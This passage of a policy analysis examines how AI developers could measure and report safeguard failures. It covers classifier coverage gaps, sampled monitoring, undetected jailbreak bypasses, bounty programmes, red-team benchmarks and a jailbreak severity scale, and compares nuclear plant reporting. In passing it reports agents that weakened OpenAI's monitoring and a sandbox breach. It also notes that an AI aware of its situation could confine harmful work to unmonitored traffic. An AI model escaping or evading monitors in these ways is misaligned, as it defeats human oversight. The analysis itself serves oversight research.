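A mandatory report would not have told California much anyway. Arnold and Llerena list questions that OpenAI's voluntary summary did not answer, many of them about safeguards: how hard the sandbox was to escape, how the safeguards on these agents differed from those on public models, whether OpenAI's monitoring caught the breach and how long that took, and whether similar incidents had happened before. California's form does not require developers to answer any of these questions.

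The EU rules probably do better, although Arnold and Llerena don't test them. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. It names cyberattacks as an example and doesn't require that the model deceived anyone. OpenAI has signed the Code, and the duty covers a model's whole life cycle, including before release. Whether the breach qualifies is still arguable, because the AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death or serious harm to property, and a theft of test answers may not be serious enough. The breach also happened a few weeks before the Commission could enforce these duties.

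### The same test for a silent gap

A classifier that misses part of its traffic for months without causing known harm, as on Anthropic's feedback platforms, meets none of the four definitions in SB 53. This case is clearer than OpenAI's breach, which at least raised a legal question under the law. Nobody stole or altered the weights, no catastrophic risk led to harm, and no loss of control caused an injury. No model deceived its developer either, because the cause was a wrongly applied flag. The answer would be the same if the unscreened traffic were a hundred times larger.

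The other duties in SB 53 don't help much. The law doesn't count giving third parties access to a model as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Contractors who rate a model's answers seem to fit that description, so the 50,000 feedback workers may not have been using a "deployed" model. If their work counted as internal use, a quarterly summary could have covered the gap, but only if Anthropic had known about it and assessed the risk.

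SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Anthropic's February risk report was wrong about the company's safeguards, but the law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A company that doesn't know about a gap can say in good faith that its classifiers are running. Whether that statement is reasonable would depend on how thoroughly the company had checked. California's whistleblower protections cover employees who report a violation or a specific and substantial danger, so they might help in some cases, but only if an employee knows about the gap.

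Under the EU Code, the gap was not a serious incident, because it led to no known harm. It might well have been a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation where a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". A developer must update its Model Report if a near miss materially undermines the case that the model's risks are acceptable. Anthropic raised its own risk rating after finding the gap, which suggests that the case had weakened, though perhaps not enough to be materially undermined. If the case was materially undermined, Anthropic would have to update the report within a reasonable time and give the AI Office access within five business days of confirming the update.

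None of the four sets of rules comes closer than this to requiring notice of a harmless safeguard gap, but the developer decides for itself whether the gap was material. The existing text allows a stricter version. Each Model Report must list the conditions under which its safety case would fail, so a developer could write that the case fails if a classifier covers less than, say, 99% of the traffic on any platform. Falling below 99% would then be a listed ground for an update. No developer has to choose a condition that specific, and few would do so voluntarily.

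All of these duties depend on the company knowing about the problem. Anthropic's gap lasted eleven months, so a six-monthly Model Report from that period would probably have contained the same mistake as its February risk report.

### What companies volunteer

Much of what outsiders know about safeguard failures comes from voluntary disclosure. OpenAI published a summary of the Hugging Face breach, and in October it described the two agents that had weakened its monitoring. These accounts help explain how a failure happened, but they can't be used to calculate failure rates, because OpenAI did not say how many agent runs it had monitored or how many tests it had run with the classifiers off. Without those totals, readers can't tell whether two known cases are alarming or a good record.

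Anthropic's periodic risk reports come closer to disclosing how often safeguards were bypassed or unavailable. An outsider can work out from the August report that coverage on the feedback platforms was 0%, but the report was published four months after the gap had closed, and the figure is available only because Anthropic found the problem and chose to describe it.

Dividing the same report's 1,197 flagged transcripts by its 133 million exchanges gives about nine per million, but this isn't a misuse rate because a transcript can contain many exchanges and a flag doesn't confirm misuse. Anthropic's September figure for models working around classifiers or permission controls is a rate with a stated denominator, though it is only an upper limit.

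Other developers mostly publish less. The 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score developers out of 100, added indicators on monitoring. The average score fell to 40, from 58 the year before, and how people use models after release, and with what effects, was among the topics on which companies were most opaque. Incentives are partly responsible, since, as Arnold and Llerena note, voluntary reporting brings more scrutiny to the companies that share the most than to those that share little. Anthropic's disclosure of its gap led to August headlines about bioweapon filters, which a competitor with an identical gap would have avoided by not reporting it.

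An outsider also cannot calculate Anthropic's overall classifier coverage for those eleven months. Anthropic has published the number of exchanges that went unscreened on the feedback platforms, but not the only other number needed, the total that its classifiers were supposed to check.

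## Can the time and traffic without a safeguard be measured?

For the most part, a developer can work out how long a safeguard was down and how much traffic went through without it, using the kinds of records that large online services already keep. The arithmetic is easy, but the results depend heavily on where the developer counts requests and what it accepts as a check.

Outsiders already time ordinary AI outages to the minute. On November 23, 2026, several Claude models returned errors at the same time. IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) put the outage at 1 hour and 18 minutes, while Anthropic's status updates reported a fix after 18 minutes. Over a 30-day month, the longer time gives an availability of 99.82% and the shorter one 99.96%, so measuring availability requires a rule for when an outage ends. The same method would work for a classifier.

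### Availability, coverage and exposure

Three formulas cover most of what a regulator would want to know:

Availability = 1 − (downtime ÷ required time)

Coverage = requests the safeguard checked ÷ requests that policy requires it to check

Unchecked exposure = (1 − coverage) × total requests

The total in the last formula is the total that policy requires the safeguard to check, which may be less than all traffic.

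Site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, have for years used similar measures called *service-level indicators*. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a guide to setting reliability targets, recommends calculating them the same way as coverage, by dividing the number of good events by the total number of events, so that 100% means nothing is broken.

Suppose a service handles one billion requests in 30 days, an average of about 1.39 million an hour, and policy requires a classifier to check all of them. The classifier fails for two hours on a busy afternoon, when traffic is twice the average, and the service keeps answering. About 5.6 million requests go unchecked (2 hours × 2 × 1.39 million). The month has 720 hours, so the classifier's availability is 1 − 2/720, or 99.72%.

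Suppose another service of the same size has no outages, but a wrong setting sends 0.5% of its traffic around the classifier all month.

| | Two-hour outage | Permanent gap on 0.5% of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | 99.72% | 100% |
| Coverage | 99.44% | 99.5% |
| Unchecked requests | 5.6 million | 5 million |

The service with the permanent gap has a perfect availability score, although it left almost as many requests unchecked as the service with the outage. It may well be the more dangerous of the two, because an outsider would struggle to predict a two-hour outage, but anyone on the unprotected route can return every day for a month.

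A target based on availability would have the same flaw. Google's engineers call the number of failures a target allows its *error budget*. A 99.9% coverage target would have a budget of one million unchecked requests in a billion, and both services would exceed it at least fivefold. But the service with the permanent gap would meet a 99.9% availability target. Availability is still worth reporting next to coverage because it helps a regulator tell a crash from a wrong setting.

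A rule would also have to define availability, because engineers use the word in two ways. Google's *Service Level Objectives* describes it as the fraction of time that a service is usable, but says engineers often calculate it as the fraction of valid requests that succeed. The second definition is close to coverage. Two companies whose safeguards always run but never check 0.5% of requests could therefore accurately report different availability, one 100% and the other 99.5%.

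Averages can also be misleading. Google gives the example of a system that handles 200 requests in every even-numbered second and none in the odd ones. Its average load is the same as that of a system handling a steady 100 per second, but its peak is twice as high. In the outage example, the monthly coverage of 99.44% includes two hours at 0%. Reporting the worst hour and the worst route along with the average would fix most of this problem.

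### Why the safeguard can't supply the total

In the permanent-gap example, the classifier receives 995 million requests and checks every one. If the developer takes both the total number of requests and the number checked from the classifier's log, coverage comes out at 100%, because the other five million requests never reached the classifier and aren't in its log.

Google warns about this problem in data pipelines, systems that process a stream of records. A pipeline can report how many records it processed and how many it should have, but these figures may omit records it failed to detect because it was misconfigured. Anthropic's feedback-platform gap was an extreme case because the flag that turned off blocking also turned off the classifier's logging.

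The total therefore has to come from a different system. Billing logs could provide it, and companies have a strong reason to keep them accurate, but they may leave out free users, employees and contractors. Serving logs are better because they are kept by the computers that run the model, which every answered request has to use.

In its worked example, Google counts requests at the load balancer, which spreads incoming traffic across servers, because that is closer to what users experience. For safeguards, it makes more sense to count next to the model, since some traffic reaches it by other routes. According to ai.rud.is, the contractors who obtained an API key from a data-labeling platform went through the vendor environment, not Anthropic's production API. A count at the entrance to the production API would presumably have missed them.

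Comparing totals can also miss unchecked requests. Suppose a model answers 1,000 requests and the classifier checks only 990 of them, but retries cause it to check 10 of those twice. The logs show 1,000 checks for 1,000 requests, which looks like full coverage. If both systems record an ID for each request, the developer can match the IDs and find the 10 requests with no check.

Such a record needs only the ID, the time, the route, the safeguard version and the result. The developer doesn't have to keep the conversation, so it could calculate coverage even for customers whose contracts forbid it to keep their data. But if it found a gap in that traffic, it could not check it for past misuse.

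Developers can't simply reuse their normal reliability dashboards to measure time and traffic without a safeguard. In Google's example, a request counts as successful unless the server returns an error code in the 500s. When the content filter on Microsoft's cloud AI service fails and lets a response through unfiltered, the response still has the code 200, the standard code for success. A dashboard built on those codes would count it as a success. Microsoft and its customers could instead count the error messages inside the responses, and a regulator could check Microsoft's figure against its customers' counts.

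### Test requests on every route

A developer can also look for gaps by sending automated test requests with a known correct outcome. For example, it could set the classifier to block a harmless code phrase, then send that phrase through each product every few minutes. If the model answers, the classifier isn't blocking requests in that product.

Google uses similar automated tests, called probers, to measure whether its services work. They catch some failures that server logs miss, such as requests that never reach the server, but they can miss problems that affect only some users. If 0.5% of requests on a route skip the classifier at random, one test has a 0.5% chance of finding the gap. About 600 tests would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰), which would take just over two days at one test every five minutes.

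Most gaps aren't random, though. On Anthropic's feedback platforms, the flag was attached to the vendors' traffic. No number of tests from an ordinary customer account would have found the gap, but one test from a contractor's account could have revealed it in May 2025. Tests therefore have to use the same kinds of accounts and settings as real users, and the test accounts must not carry special flags.

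This means testing many routes, but the tests would add little traffic. The November outage affected four Claude products (the API, the website, Claude Code and Claude Cowork) and at least five models. If five models each ran on all four products, there would be 20 combinations, and testing each one every five minutes would take about 173,000 requests a month. For a service with a billion requests a month, that is less than 0.02% of traffic. Contractor platforms, internal tools and cloud partners would require more tests.

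Tests cover only the routes that someone has listed, and Anthropic might have left its feedback platforms off the list. A count at the model's servers would still have included traffic from those platforms, which is a good reason to use both methods.

A dispute over election information in October 2026 illustrates how little outsiders can tell about differences between a chatbot's API and its website. Dewey Square Group, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, put voters' questions to seven chatbots. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on voting about one time in three. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes reporting by NPR, Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because the researchers did part of their work through its API. The nonprofit replied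 that it had compared Claude's answers on the API and the website and found them similar.

Both statements could be true. The safeguards could have been active on both routes, on neither, or only on the website but with little effect on the answers to these questions. The researchers couldn't tell which by comparing the answers. They would have needed a record of which safeguards ran on each request, which they didn't have.

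Anthropic may also never have meant those safeguards to run on the API, in which case their absence wasn't a gap. It had recently changed Claude's default instructions on its website to improve responses to requests for voting advice, and such instructions can easily differ between products. Wrong registration deadlines are much less dangerous than a biological weapon, but a published table of which safeguards are supposed to run on which routes, with the coverage of each, would already have answered most of the question.

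### Exemptions, refusals and weak checks

Coverage leaves out exempt requests, so it can be much higher than the share of all traffic that was checked. Suppose a developer exempts 40 million of its 1 billion requests, and a fault leaves another 5 million unchecked. Coverage is 955 million out of 960 million, or 99.5%, but the classifier checked only 95.5% of all traffic.

Under Microsoft's label-only setting for approved customers, the classifier runs but does not block content. A log that recorded only whether the classifier ran would count this traffic as fully protected, so the log should also record whether the classifier could block. Even without special approval, customers of some models can set the filter to block only the most severe content, so two requests that both passed through a working filter may have had very different protection.

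If the service in the outage example had failed closed, refusing every request for those two hours, the classifier's availability would still be 99.72%, but no unchecked answers would have gone out. Coverage should therefore count only requests that the model answered. Counting the 5.6 million refused requests as unchecked would give this service the same 99.44% coverage as one that kept answering.

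Google advises against aiming for 100% reliability, because parts fail, updates cause outages, and each extra fraction of a percent costs more. This advice is sensible for availability but applies less well to coverage. A fail-closed service can get very close to 100% coverage by refusing whatever it can't check, although its customers will face more interruptions and may not know why. In the November status updates, Anthropic reported that it had found the cause of the errors but didn't name it, so readers couldn't tell whether the fault was in a classifier or elsewhere.

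Google suggests measuring degraded mode with a "quality" indicator, the share of responses that a service gave in an undegraded state. Its example is a mobile game that shows generic pictures when the database of players' data is down. A developer could similarly report the share of requests that a fallback classifier handled. The measure would also need a time limit, because a blocking check that finishes after the user has read the answer is worth much less and shouldn't count towards coverage.

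A classifier can also get worse without any switch to a fallback, for example after a bad update. Developers can detect this by sending test requests with known answers. Suppose a developer sends a fresh sample of 1,000 dangerous prompts each day, and the classifier usually blocks 950. Chance alone would rarely move that number by more than about 14, so a drop to 900 almost certainly means something has changed.

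The test prompts have to resemble real traffic, as Google points out about its own test data. Microsoft trained and tested its main text filters on eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others. A request in Swahili, which isn't one of the eight, would count as checked, but English test prompts wouldn't show how well the check worked. These tests also wouldn't show how often real attackers get through undetected, which is much harder to measure.

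### Monitors that check a sample

Offline monitors often check only a sample of traffic. At Anthropic, they check all of some traffic and a fraction of a percent of other traffic. If policy requires a monitor to check 1% of requests and it checks that 1%, the formula gives coverage of 100%, which would mislead most readers. A developer should report both the sampling rate and how much of the planned sample the monitor checked.

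A low sampling rate can still be useful against repeated misbehavior. If a monitor picks each action at random with probability *p*, the chance that it checks at least one of *k* harmful actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. At a 1% sampling rate, that chance is 1% for one harmful action, 39% for 50, and 95% for 300. A low rate is much less useful if one action is enough to do the damage.

It also assumes that the sampling is random. In a passage quoted by thezvi, Anthropic admits that its monitoring excludes some agent use in ways that an AI with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict. If an agent did all its harmful work in the excluded part, the chance of detection would be zero at any value of *p*. Anthropic logs most of the non-coding use it excludes from monitoring, so it could at least count that traffic.

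An average rate across all traffic would hide the weakest areas. According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all happened on traffic that Anthropic sampled at a fraction of a percent. Heavily monitored coding agents would have raised the average without improving coverage of that traffic. It is also unclear how to calculate an average, because Anthropic's figures variously count completions, tool calls and tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). It would be safer to report a separate figure for each type of traffic and state its unit.

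### Models on other companies' clouds

Some customers never deal with the company that made the model. Microsoft, for example, offers OpenAI's models through its own cloud, with its own content filters and abuse monitoring, and approves the customers who may turn those filters off. OpenAI may not have the records needed to calculate coverage for this traffic, and a rule that applies only to model developers could exclude that traffic.

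The obvious solution is to require whoever runs the servers to count the requests and whoever runs a safeguard to count the checks. On Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft could supply both numbers for its content filter. If another company ran an additional safeguard on the same traffic, the two companies would have to match their records by request ID. The developer's report could then list each cloud partner separately and mark coverage as unknown where a partner supplied no data, so the regulator would at least know which large partners to ask.

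The developer could open an ordinary account with the partner and send test requests to see whether the default filters were working. The regulator would still need the partner's records to find out how many customers had permission to turn the filters off and how much traffic those customers sent.

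## Can the rate at which safeguards are defeated be measured?

A developer can find out when a safeguard was unavailable by comparing its own records. But a successful bypass looks like any other request in the log, so the developer can report only the bypasses that someone noticed later.

### What a count of known bypasses leaves out

If *B* bypasses occur in a quarter and the developer detects a share *d* of them, it will report *d* × *B*. The regulator gets the product without knowing either factor. Take two developers of similar size:

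| | Developer X | Developer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Bypasses that occurred | 1,000 | 400 |
| Share detected | 20% | 80% |
| Bypasses reported | 200 | 320 |

Developer X had two and a half times as many bypasses, but anyone ranking the two companies by their reports would put X ahead.

Trends can mislead in the same way. If X halves its bypasses to 500 and doubles its detection rate to 40% over a year, it will report 200 again despite both improvements. If it instead improves only its detection rate, to 80%, the reported number will quadruple to 800 although its safeguards are no weaker.

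A regulator who knew *d* could divide the reported figure by it to get *B*. But a developer can't calculate *d* from the bypasses it caught without also knowing how many it missed.

### Why better detection creates a pile of false alarms

Real bypasses are so rare that running a more sensitive detector over the traffic would mostly flag innocent exchanges. If 100 million exchanges included 100 real bypasses, even a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everything else would find 90 bypasses and raise about 100,000 false alarms. About one flag in 1,100 would be real.

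Somebody has to review those flags, and at five minutes each, that would take more than 8,000 hours, or about a year of work for four people.

A developer that skipped the review and reported the raw number of flags would be reporting almost entirely false alarms. If real bypasses doubled to 200, the number of flags would rise from 100,090 to 100,180, a change too small to notice. But if the false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to 0.11%, perhaps because more biology students signed up, the number would increase by 10,000.

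A second automated check greatly reduces the reviewers' work. If it keeps 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones, reviewers have about 1,080 flags to read, which takes around 90 hours, and 81 of them are real bypasses. However, nine more bypasses go undetected. Anthropic's heavy filtering of its monitors' alerts makes the same tradeoff more severely, discarding most of the real cases in two categories.

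### Searching the developer's own traffic

Developers already publish some of the misuse they detect. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), includes a case study of a suspected Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organizations. Anthropic picked its cases because they were notable and novel, and says they aren't typical misuse. The number of cases therefore depends on what Anthropic chose to include, and can't serve as the numerator of a rate. Detected misuse also doesn't necessarily involve a bypass, since a criminal may get plenty of help from requests that no classifier was meant to block.

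Only one of the cases, an instance of distillation, involved Anthropic's stronger Fable or Mythos models. That may be because the safeguards on those models work well, because attackers had less time with the models, or because successful attackers were harder to spot.

Re-scanning stored conversations comes closer to an estimate of *B*, partly because the developer can search them for newly discovered jailbreaks. The developer can also compare two searches to estimate the total, much as ecologists estimate the fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose Developer X's regular monitor found 200 bypasses, and a separate re-scan with a different method found 150, including 30 that the monitor had already caught. The monitor caught 20% of the bypasses found by the re-scan, so its 200 detections suggest about 1,000 bypasses in all.

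This works only if the two methods fail independently. Different models often miss the same subtle conversations. When they do, the two searches overlap too much, and the estimate of *B* comes out too low.

Data retention sets a harder limit. Anthropic could look back over eleven months of traffic from its feedback platforms because it had kept the transcripts, but it defends a 30-day retention period for customers' data. If attackers had used a jailbreak at a steady rate for 90 days before anyone discovered it, re-scanning 30 days of logs would cover only a third of the cases. Some business customers have *zero data retention*, an agreement that the developer won't store their conversations. If these customers accounted for 40% of the affected traffic, the re-scan would cover only 20% of the cases.

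Live monitoring can continue under such agreements, but less information is available afterwards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that because of its retention commitments, the company can't always give a detailed reason for stopping an agent. Some API requests also have no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor checks each one but can't link them into a full record of what the agent did.

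### What bug bounties turn up

Outsiders find many of the jailbreaks that developers' own searches miss. But a bounty program only lists techniques, so a technique that one researcher tried twice counts the same as one that criminals used 10,000 times. Even the techniques are hard to count. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public methods. A developer can choose to count a hundred closely related jailbreaks as one or as a hundred.

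The totals also depend on who is allowed to submit reports. As of their August 2026 article, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. A company with no program for reporting jailbreaks can truthfully report zero program submissions even when people have found jailbreaks.

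Where programs exist, their terms keep most of the results from the public. In programs covering biological, chemical and similar weapons, researchers must be accepted and sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the program without the company's express consent. Under OpenAI's terms, "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA". Some secrecy is plainly necessary, because a working jailbreak for weapons questions is dangerous until the developer fixes it. It's much harder to justify stopping a researcher from saying, a year after the fix, that the jailbreak existed.

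According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the agreements are broad enough to stop researchers from telling governments or other affected developers. The same agreements would therefore hinder a regulator who wanted to check a company's count against the researchers' own records. The company also grades the severity of each submission, often by a rubric it doesn't publish, and it has a reputation to protect. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse partly for this reason.

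Anthropic's newer program for reporting jailbreaks in Fable 5 is a partial exception. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a nondisclosure agreement, publish it once the timing is agreed, and report it to other companies.

### Attack tests and their percentages

Benchmarks avoid the problem of unnoticed bypasses, because the tester makes every attempt and knows which ones were supposed to fail. They give a proper percentage with a known base. The trouble is that the percentage depends enormously on the attempts. The Astra card contains three tests of biology safeguards that covered both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

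| Test | Sol's failures | Astra's failures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's severe requests, model alone | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI's jailbreak prompts for severe requests, model alone | 89.7% | 1.8% |
| SecureBio's harmful requests, with safeguards | 33.8% | 17.1% |

Sol's failure rate is 6%, 34% or 90%, depending on the test. On the same tests, Astra is about 28 times, 50 times or twice as good.

The 89.7% is so high because OpenAI had attacker models write prompts designed to get past GPT models like Sol. OpenAI warns that the results don't represent real traffic. It had trained Astra against attacks of this kind, which would normally make Astra's good score suspect, but half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the training. Neither of OpenAI's two tests in the table included the classifiers that run in production.

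SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested a configuration with safeguards and used its own list of what a model should refuse. The higher failure rate it found for Astra may partly reflect a disagreement about what belongs on that list. SecureBio has also noted that answers counted as failures can vary greatly in how dangerous they are. In the same test, Astra allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99% for Sol, so some of the improvement came from refusing more requests of all kinds.

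Even with a fixed set of prompts, the failure rate depends on whether requests or attempts are counted. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* used 7,826 harmful requests and generated hundreds of thousands of attempts to get them answered. In a hypothetical result where attackers succeeded on 78 requests after 300,000 attempts, the failure rate would be 1% per request and 0.026% per attempt. The rate per request is closer to what matters, since an attacker who fails can usually try again.

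OpenAI's tests with longer conversations account for this by giving the attacker a budget of attempts. With a budget of 50, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. At a failure rate of 1.8% per attempt, an attacker making 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 60% of the time (1 − 0.982⁵⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer may ban the account long before the fiftieth, so this is only a rough guide to how quickly small rates add up.

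A result of zero must be interpreted just as carefully. OpenAI gave four private red-teaming companies access to Astra and feedback on which layer had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required unlocking behavior that the policies forbid without making the model much less capable. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations.

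*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that in January 2026 Anthropic's defenses similarly withstood 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak. This result can't be used with the rule of three to put the success rate below 3 in 198,000, because the rule assumes a random sample from a stable population, and attackers learn. A month later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) developed a stronger method of attack, and the earlier attempts could not have measured how well the defenses would do against it.

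### Why the effort may matter more than the percentage

AISI tests safeguards by having experts pose as attackers, with the companies' cooperation. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, and that jailbroken models give forbidden information almost as accurately as models without safeguards. A measure that recorded only whether a system can be jailbroken would therefore give every developer tested the same result.

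The time AISI's experts needed is much more informative than the success rate. The report compares two systems released six months apart, both tested on biological misuse. Experts broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, but needed more than seven hours and a new jailbreak to break the second. The two attacks worked about equally well, so success rates would not have shown that the second system took about 40 times as much expert work to break. The extra hours would deter many people who might spend 10 minutes copying an attack from the internet, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts.

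Measuring effort also reveals differences that a company-wide percentage would hide. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the nonprofit FAR.AI, AISI's red-team lead said that jailbreaking different providers' latest models took from about 30 minutes to five hours. Requests outside the best-protected subjects can take about 10 minutes. A model may therefore look very robust in its system card and produce embarrassing answers on social media the same day. AISI also found almost no relationship between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack. Capability explained about 10% of the variation, so a regulator can't assume that a more capable model is better protected.

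Testers still find jailbreaks within hours or days in more recent evaluations. In April 2026, AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak of the cybersecurity safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. CNAS reports that AISI found a jailbreak for single replies from Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic still said after the launch that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, presumably because it considered this one too narrow to count.

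However, time to a first success is a noisy measure. If discoveries came at random at a constant rate, a single search that succeeded after seven hours would be consistent with an average of anything from about 2 hours to more than 250. Several teams would have to repeat the search before a regulator could say that a system defeated in seven hours was better than one defeated in four. A 40-fold difference is more convincing, though AISI has only one search for each system.

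The hours needed to find a jailbreak also depend on who is searching and what they can see. AISI's testers often have inside information, and automated attackers can run continuously. OpenAI measured one part of its automated testing of Astra at 200,000 hours of computing on a standard chip, counting only the model under attack. There is no agreed way to convert that into expert hours. Once somebody publishes a jailbreak, others can use it with almost no effort.

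Despite these problems, the effort needed to defeat a safeguard could be a usable standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends that companies adopt measurable indicators of how well their safeguards work and set a level that each indicator must reach. For example, a company could commit to keeping a model on sale only while three expert teams each fail to find a universal jailbreak in 40 hours. The company would find it much harder to meet that commitment by choosing easy prompts.

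### Whether every bypass should count equally

Two of the world's strongest models went offline in June 2026 because of a disagreement about the severity of one jailbreak. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Amazon researchers then found a way to make it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

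According to CNAS, the administration called the event a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner", while Anthropic called it a potential jailbreak that was narrow and non-universal. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no details of the security concern. It later tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the exploit demonstration. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts more ordinary coding.

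There was another disputed case in Fable 5's first week. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. A quarterly count for Fable 5 could have included both events, one or neither, depending on who counted.

After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft *Cyber Jailbreak Severity* framework, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four scales:

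- *Capability gain*: how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available.
- *Breadth*: how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- *Ease of weaponization*: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability*: how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The sum gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Assessors can raise the level if it seems too low for the danger, for instance when no fix will be available soon, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the assessment stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

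Each CJS level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If each level were five times as serious, one CJS-4 jailbreak would matter as much as 125 at CJS-1. A regulator would then need the number of jailbreaks at each level, because a plain total would be nearly useless.

Measuring against existing tools is sensible, because a model that repeats what every scanner can find adds little danger. But it means the same jailbreak can score differently over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have rated highly, but the same jailbreak producing the same output today would be rated CJS-0. A company's count of serious jailbreaks could therefore fall from one year to the next because its competitors' models had improved, even if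 its own safeguards had not changed.

If Anthropic's account of the Amazon jailbreak is right, the jailbreak would probably score close to zero, because other models could do the same things. That score may well be right, but if every developer can point to the others' unprotected models, a weakness they all share will look harmless at each company. CNAS would have the government make the assessment. It would also consider whether a jailbreak works only for a single reply or throughout a long agent task, which Anthropic's draft doesn't score separately.

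### When the government makes the attempts

The US government has measured a bypass rate at airport checkpoints. Undercover investigators from the Department of Homeland Security tried to carry mock explosives and banned weapons through checkpoints run by the department's own Transportation Security Administration (TSA). In June 2015, ABC News reported that they had succeeded in 67 of 70 tests, or about 96%. Although 70 tests is a small sample, the true rate was very likely between 88% and 99%. The department reassigned the TSA's acting head within hours of the report.

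The number of guns that screeners catch does not show what share they miss. The TSA found 2,653 firearms in carry-on bags in 2015 and 3,957 in 2017. More passengers may have been bringing guns, or screeners may have become better at finding them. The investigators' figure did not have this ambiguity because they knew about every attempt, including the ones the screeners missed.

They repeated the exercise in 2017, and ABC News reported a failure rate of around 80%. That looks like a modest improvement, but it's hard to be sure without knowing how many tests there were or whether they were equally difficult. The full results were classified, and the inspector general's public summary gave no rate. The public learned both percentages from the press. These figures estimate how often a trained investigator with a hidden weapon gets through, not how many real weapons are on planes.

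AISI's work is the nearest equivalent for AI, but companies generally know that AISI is testing them. In a covert version, government testers would open ordinary accounts and try known jailbreaks on the live product while the developer's bans and log reviews were operating. This would give a bypass rate based on a known number of attempts. If the testers also recorded which of their successful attacks the developer later noticed, they could estimate *d*, which is missing from every developer's own count.

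Suppose testers got 200 bypasses past Developer X's safeguards and its staff later detected 40 of them. The detection rate would be 20%, with a margin of error from about 15% to 26%. If X also reported 200 real bypasses, that rate would imply that about 770 to 1,330 had occurred. The testers would have to keep their attacks up to date, because X's staff would recognize old jailbreaks more easily than ones that real attackers invented last month. Testing with old jailbreaks would therefore overstate the detection rate and make the estimate of real bypasses too low.

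## What happened when nuclear plants had to report safety-system unavailability?

US nuclear plants have sent the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) quarterly figures on the condition of their safety equipment since 2000, under its Reactor Oversight Process. For the first six years, these included an unavailability percentage (100% minus availability). The NRC calls the indicators "voluntarily reported", but its public table covers every operating plant, presumably because few companies want to refuse the agency that licenses their reactors.

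### How the reporting works

The NRC started the Reactor Oversight Process because its earlier plant assessments were seen as subjective, inconsistent and opaque, according to *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a paper by the agency's head of operations. The new system used numbers wherever possible. For example, plants measure emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation and the percentage of emergency sirens that work.

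The *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2001) sets the reporting rules. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wrote it with NRC staff. Plants have until the 21st of the month after each quarter to submit their data. The NRC reviews the figures and posts them online with the plant's comments, which should be understandable to the general public. It withholds the details of its security indicators to avoid helping an adversary.

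Each indicator gets a color, and the NRC has set the consequences of each color in advance. Green means normal oversight, white may bring extra oversight, yellow leads to specific NRC actions, and red means an unacceptable loss of safety margin. The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant, and its inspections have included checks of the reported data.

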